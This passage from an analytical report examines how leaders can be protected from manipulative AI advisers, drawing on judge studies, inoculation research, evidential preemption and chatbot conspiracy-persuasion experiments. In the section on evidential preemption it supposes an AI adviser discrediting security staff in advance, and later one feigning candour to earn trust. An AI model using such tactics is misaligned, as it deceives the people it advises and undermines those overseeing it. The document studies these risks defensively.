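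Judges' reactions to algorithms vary too. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode such advice. The 70% overstates the score's influence, since the judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed defendants for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. A leader who overrules an AI adviser could likewise make a better or worse decision.

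### A course for 1,559 judges

The largest relevant trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training designed for it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

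Judges who received the specific training were more likely to adopt the assistant, and they used it more and for longer. They also inappropriately delegated a smaller share of tasks to it, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). This is encouraging, because a course that only made judges suspicious would probably have reduced their overall use of the assistant too.

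However, the assistant was supposed to help the judges and had no hidden aim. The judges also had no support staff, and according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, only about a quarter had ever used a large language model. A head of government who has used a chatbot for two years may have habits that a course can't easily change.

### An average and a single person

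Even a trial on a thousand heads of government, if there were that many, would not show how a method affects one of them. Suppose that people normally move 10 points towards a chatbot's position, and that a warning cuts the average to 5. Each of these invented groups would produce that result:

| What the warning does to 100 people | Average movement |
|---|---|
| All 100 move 5 points instead of 10 | 5 points |
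| 50 stop moving altogether, and 50 still move 10 | 5 points |
| 75 stop moving altogether, and 25 move 20 because the warning backfires | 5 points |

An ordinary experiment can't easily distinguish these cases, because each participant either sees the warning or doesn't, and nobody observes how far the same person's views would have shifted otherwise. If the shifts among warned people varied unusually widely, this would suggest that the warning had helped some far more than others, but it wouldn't show which people it helped most.

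Testing one leader repeatedly would be more direct, but it would take too long. If the amount the leader's views moved varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, an aide would need about 250 conversations with the warning and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. Each conversation would need a new topic, and once warned, the leader couldn't forget the warning for the conversations meant to go without it.

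The average effect among online volunteers is still a reasonable first guess when an aide has no better estimate, but it doesn't justify telling a particular leader that a warning has halved their risk.

### Would leaders turn up?

There is little public evidence on how often senior people attend security training, but institutions sometimes exempt them. For example, the US House of Representatives already required cybersecurity training for its staff in 2019, when two members proposed making it compulsory for all members too. The candidates' FBI briefing in 2016 lasted 13 minutes, much shorter than the courses that have worked best.

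Leaders may also think they don't need training, like the doctors who believed that drug promotions influenced mainly their colleagues. Others may feel safe because they avoid AI. In a survey of US federal judges, 20.4% said they never used AI at work or at home (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges (Northwestern University, *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools*, 2026), but judges who dislike AI may have been more or less willing to reply.

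The Pakistani trial suggests a way to make training more attractive to leaders. A leader who would refuse a course on being manipulated might accept one on getting better advice from AI, with exercises on spotting bad advice built in. The course should probably be private and use examples from the leader's kind of work, since a leader could easily dismiss a lesson about holiday emails or yoga headlines.

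Protecting a leader's staff might matter as much as protecting the leader. A minister who never uses a chatbot at work still reads memos that officials may have drafted with one. If five aides consult the same AI and all recommend the same policy, the minister may mistake their agreement for five independent opinions. Staff are also easier to train, because an employer can make a course compulsory and give them time for it.

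A government could test whether the training works by training half of a group of 400 officials and comparing them with the rest. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations, which is about the size of the smallest effect that any of the five prebunking videos had on recognising manipulation. The average improvement would be a useful measure because a government benefits when its memos improve overall, even if some officials learn nothing.

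Trained staff can't help with a conversation they never hear about, and they may hesitate to criticise an argument the leader already likes. An office that trains its staff would therefore need to explicitly assign someone to object.

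## Would protection against persuasion also block good reasons to change one's mind?

An official assigned to object will sometimes be right, and so will an AI adviser. A leader who has learned to resist them may reject a good argument for the same reason as a bad one. This risk is greater with a warning that only lowers trust in an adviser, because it reduces the influence of honest advice as well as manipulation, while checking the adviser's claims mostly reduces the influence of manipulation.

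### Criticism that confirms the warning

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes a way of protecting a belief without refuting anything. A speaker makes a claim and adds that other people will soon say the opposite, implying that their evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. In one example from 2015, the television commentator Bill O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama and that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited. He then gave his own explanation without saying what was wrong with Obama's.

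Begby argues that a listener can reasonably be swayed by a warning about opposing evidence. A listener who has good reason to believe what a speaker says also has good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of the evidence on both sides. When the opposing evidence turns up, the listener already expects it, so it changes their beliefs less than a surprise would. Begby calls the exploitative use of this method "epistemic grooming".

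In the worst case, opposition strengthens the belief. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult, and that these outsiders will deny it. When they do, his prediction comes true, and his followers may trust him more. Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child sex ring in a Washington pizzeria. A believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Others on his online forum decided that he was a paid actor, which they took as further proof of a cover-up.

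Nguyen uses "epistemic bubble" for a group that hasn't heard the other side, and "echo chamber" for one that has learned to distrust it. New information can burst a bubble, but it may only reinforce an echo chamber. In a leader's office, appointing an official critic therefore does little good if the leader has already learned to discount what the critic says.

An AI adviser could use the same method against the people trying to protect the leader. It might tell the leader that the security staff will soon accuse it of manipulation, as they do with every new system. The aide's next warning would then sound like proof that the adviser understands the staff.

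### Does a prediction give anyone a reason?

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, agrees that such warnings can sway people but denies that the warning itself gives them a good reason to ignore the other side. If a stranger tells you it is 2 pm and adds that other people may say it's 4 pm, the warning should make you trust the stranger less, because you have learned that there is some disagreement about the time. If a law professor gives a similar warning about a court ruling, you may reasonably ignore a contrary opinion from someone in a bar, but you could have done that without the warning, because you already had good reason to trust the professor more.

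The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers another test. In it, two equally qualified experts disagree, each is ready to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. If the warnings worked, your belief would depend on the coin toss. Begby accepts that the warnings should fail here, but thinks they can work when you have good reason to trust one expert and know nothing about the other. Butzer replies that even then you learn from the warning that somebody disagrees, so you should become a little less confident as soon as you hear it.

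Butzer's view seems right for a warning that only predicts disagreement. The outsiders would deny that the Martian ghosts existed whether or not they did, so their denial can't be evidence either way. But some warnings also tell people something new about the source, for example that the person who wrote a reassuring safety report owns shares in the company. Butzer sets aside warnings that discredit a source, but a listener can have good reason to act on one if it is true.

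### How inoculation differs

An inoculation message also predicts the other side's argument, but then refutes it. A doctor might tell a parent that they will see a study online linking a vaccine to autism, and that the journal retracted it because its data were unreliable. The parent can check this without trusting the doctor. If the refutation is sound, the parent loses nothing by resisting the argument.

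Defenders of such methods can also point out that distrust is sometimes correct. Nguyen says that someone who opposed the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to believe that most people around them were untrustworthy and out to undermine their beliefs. Begby likewise thinks that preemption can help people with limited time and knowledge make sense of complicated evidence. A leader who hears forty arguments a day, for example, needs some of this help.

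But inoculation can also protect a mistaken belief. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early. Doctors no longer recommend this for most people. If the protection had lasted, McGuire's students would have been slower to accept the better advice.

Even a sound refutation can make people more resistant than it justifies, because it often protects them against arguments that nobody has answered, including good ones. Whoever writes the message also chooses which objections to include, and may answer a weak version of each. People who see only weak objections refuted may wrongly conclude that no strong ones exist.

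### What suspicion costs

A simple calculation shows what a leader loses by trusting an adviser less. Suppose the leader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. An honest adviser would argue for it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, because even honest advisers make mistakes. A manipulator would argue for it every time. If h is the leader's estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest, the chances of hearing the argument are

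if the claim is true: T = 0.8h + (1 − h)

if the claim is false: F = 0.2h + (1 − h)

and after hearing it, the leader should believe the claim with probability T / (T + F).

If the leader is 90% sure that the adviser is honest, T is 0.82 and F is 0.28, so the leader's belief rises from 50% to about 75%. If a warning cuts that trust to 50%, the belief rises only to 60%. The leader can't tell which kind of adviser is speaking, so the warning lowers the leader's final belief by about 15 points whether the adviser is honest or manipulative.

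Even an imperfect check that could tell manipulators from honest advisers would do better. Suppose it catches 80% of manipulators and wrongly flags 10% of honest advisers, and the leader starts out 90% sure the adviser is honest and updates correctly on the check's result. The table shows the leader's average belief after hearing the argument.

| Defence | When the adviser is honest | When the adviser is a manipulator |
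|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| A warning that cuts trust to 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The imperfect check | 77% | 64% |
| Knowing for certain | 80% | 50% |

The check protects nearly as well as the warning, and it makes honest advice slightly more persuasive. A defence like this is possible for people too, since the lesson about authority figures described earlier made legitimate advertisements more convincing. The evidence that prebunking games improve judgement is disputed, but one briefing left belief in true claims unchanged.

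The warning could be justified. If half of all such advisers really were manipulators, 60% would be the right level of belief, and the leader who stayed at 75% would be too trusting. A warning does harm when it exaggerates the danger, so a good one should include at least a rough estimate of how likely manipulation is.

Suspicion can also grow with each argument an adviser makes. A manipulator argues for the claim every time and an honest adviser only half the time, so a leader who began with 50% trust should have about 33% after hearing the argument. If the same adviser then argues for a second, unrelated claim that a manipulator would also favour, the leader's belief in that claim rises only to 56%. For a third such claim, it rises only to 53%. An honest adviser who happened to favour all three claims would have almost no influence left, unless the leader found out that the earlier ones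 were true.

Suspicion doesn't weaken advice against the claim. If the adviser declines to argue for the claim, it can't be a manipulator, and the leader's belief in the claim falls to 20% however suspicious the leader was. In practice, a clever manipulator might sometimes argue against its own interest to earn trust.

### Persuasion towards truth and falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

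| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, arguing against a false theory was not clearly more persuasive on average than arguing for it, although it was more likely to produce very large changes in belief. People also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory, so satisfaction is again a poor guide to an adviser's honesty.

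Costello and colleagues did not test a warning, but their results allow a rough estimate of the harm one might do. Suppose a warning halved the chatbot's influence in both directions, and that equal numbers of people met chatbots arguing for falsehood and for truth. With the ordinary chatbot, the warning would prevent about 6 points of persuasion towards falsehood and lose about 6.5 points of persuasion towards truth. With the version told to be accurate, it would prevent only 2.3 points and lose 5.5. The net loss from a general warning therefore grows as AI systems become more honest.

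People who already trusted AI more changed their views more, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that lowering trust would weaken both kinds of persuasion. An earlier paper, *Just the Facts*, is more encouraging. People who knew a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory still changed their views nearly as much as others, so strong evidence may persuade people even when they have been warned.

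Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved persuasion even though the chatbot's claims were mostly accurate. It also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this could be a problem for a government that wants to use chatbots to inform people and build support for a policy. An honest health campaign might lose influence by disclosing its aim, while a dishonest one could lie about it. The experiment can't show whether people's opinions improved, because it used policy questions with no agreed answer. Orchinik and Rand also leave persuasion for good causes to future research.

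The tutorial LLMimic reduced both the share of people persuaded to give to charity and the share who paid the chatbot with no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance, but they see some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the tutorial gave more to charity than the others ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). These comparisons are weak evidence because no one paid real money and they leave out everyone who refused. The tutorial may have changed who agreed to pay as well as how much they gave.

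Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than people who had watched the video did, which Fan and colleagues find encouraging. But this rating was based on whether people felt they had enough information to decide, and the chatbot was steering them towards "featured" hotels. In an automated analysis, its most common tactics were presenting information in a biased way and suggesting that rooms were scarce. The players may therefore have felt better informed by a biased source.

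### Correcting claims afterwards

The best evidence that a defence can preserve good persuasion comes from the corrections that followed the conspiracy conversations. When the chatbot had misled people, Costello and colleagues told them so and had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, the correction reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. In the fourth, corrections reversed the false persuasion but preserved the effect of arguments against the theories.

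A leader's office could use the same principle by checking an adviser's main claims after a conversation and before any decision. If the claims are accurate, the leader can stay persuaded. But the participants were corrected immediately by researchers who already knew that the chatbot had misled them. An aide would have to discover that the adviser had misled the leader, perhaps weeks later.

Some misleading arguments also contain few false claims to correct. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the chatbot raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

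### Who chooses the protected beliefs?

Anyone can use inoculation, whatever view they want to protect. Governments have already used it against misinformation, as Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026) describe in *Inoculation Against Misinformation*, and Google has also run campaigns. A campaign of 90-second videos can reach about 5 million views, according to CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*. Viewers have some freedom to apply lessons about persuasion techniques to any side, including the government's, but they have much less freedom when a message protects a particular policy.

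Unelected staff would probably write an elected leader's briefings. The official who prepares a defence of human review for cyberattacks may sincerely believe in it and also run the department that does the reviewing. Inoculating the leader against every objection would let that official entrench the policy without having to win the argument again. The leader should therefore choose which commitments to protect, and someone who opposes each one should read the briefing on it first. It may be safer to protect procedures, such as always hearing a second opinion, than conclusions about which policy is best.

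Leaders can also use these methods on other people. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company expects outside evaluators to criticise the testing of a new model. The week before their report appears, the chief executive tells staff that the evaluators will call the tests rushed, as they do with every release. Employees may then treat the report as the usual complaint and never read the evidence. The chief executive may also come to believe that it is just the usual complaint. Nguyen argues that echo chambers are excellent tools for keeping power, and that people probably set up or maintain many of them for that purpose.

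Training people to recognise manipulation techniques gives them another excuse to ignore critics. A leader who has learned that emotional language is a manipulation technique can dismiss a grieving family's complaint for using it, even if everything the family says is true.

### Leaving room to change one's mind

One safeguard is to write down, before hearing the arguments, what evidence would justify changing one's mind. For the review of cyberattacks, a leader might agree to reconsider once there is good evidence that the AI system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 recommendations. The 200 correct recommendations in the earlier example are far too few, since the same calculation would require about 3,000 in a row. The adviser then has a clear standard to meet, and the leader can't quietly raise it once it has been met.

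There seems to be no experiment on whether deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind keeps people open to good arguments while protecting them from bad ones. A leader could block good arguments by setting a standard that no evidence could meet, such as proof that the system will never make a mistake. An adviser that knows the standard could also supply misleading evidence to meet it, so somebody else should collect the evidence. Nobody can list every good reason in advance, so if a new kind of argument appears, the leader could delay the decision and have an independent expert examine it instead of rejecting it because it isn't on the list.

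The leader can also test the warning by asking whether the evaluators would have made the same criticism if the warning were false. They probably would have if the tests really were rushed, so their report can't confirm that they complain about everything. Their record would be better evidence. If they had approved seven of the company's last ten models, the chief executive's warning would be wrong.

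If people can check an adviser's argument, a leader's aide could remove the adviser's name and give the reasoning to an expert. For example, if the adviser says that a treaty permits an inspection, the expert can read the treaty, and it hardly matters whether the adviser is honest. This works less well when the evidence is secret or depends on the adviser's own analysis, because the leader then has to decide how far to trust the source.

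These safeguards may weaken the protection, as the advice to consider both sides seems to have done in Banas and Miller's experiment. A leader who stays open to good arguments will sometimes be persuaded by a bad one, so an irreversible decision should also require the agreement of someone who hasn't been talking to the same adviser.
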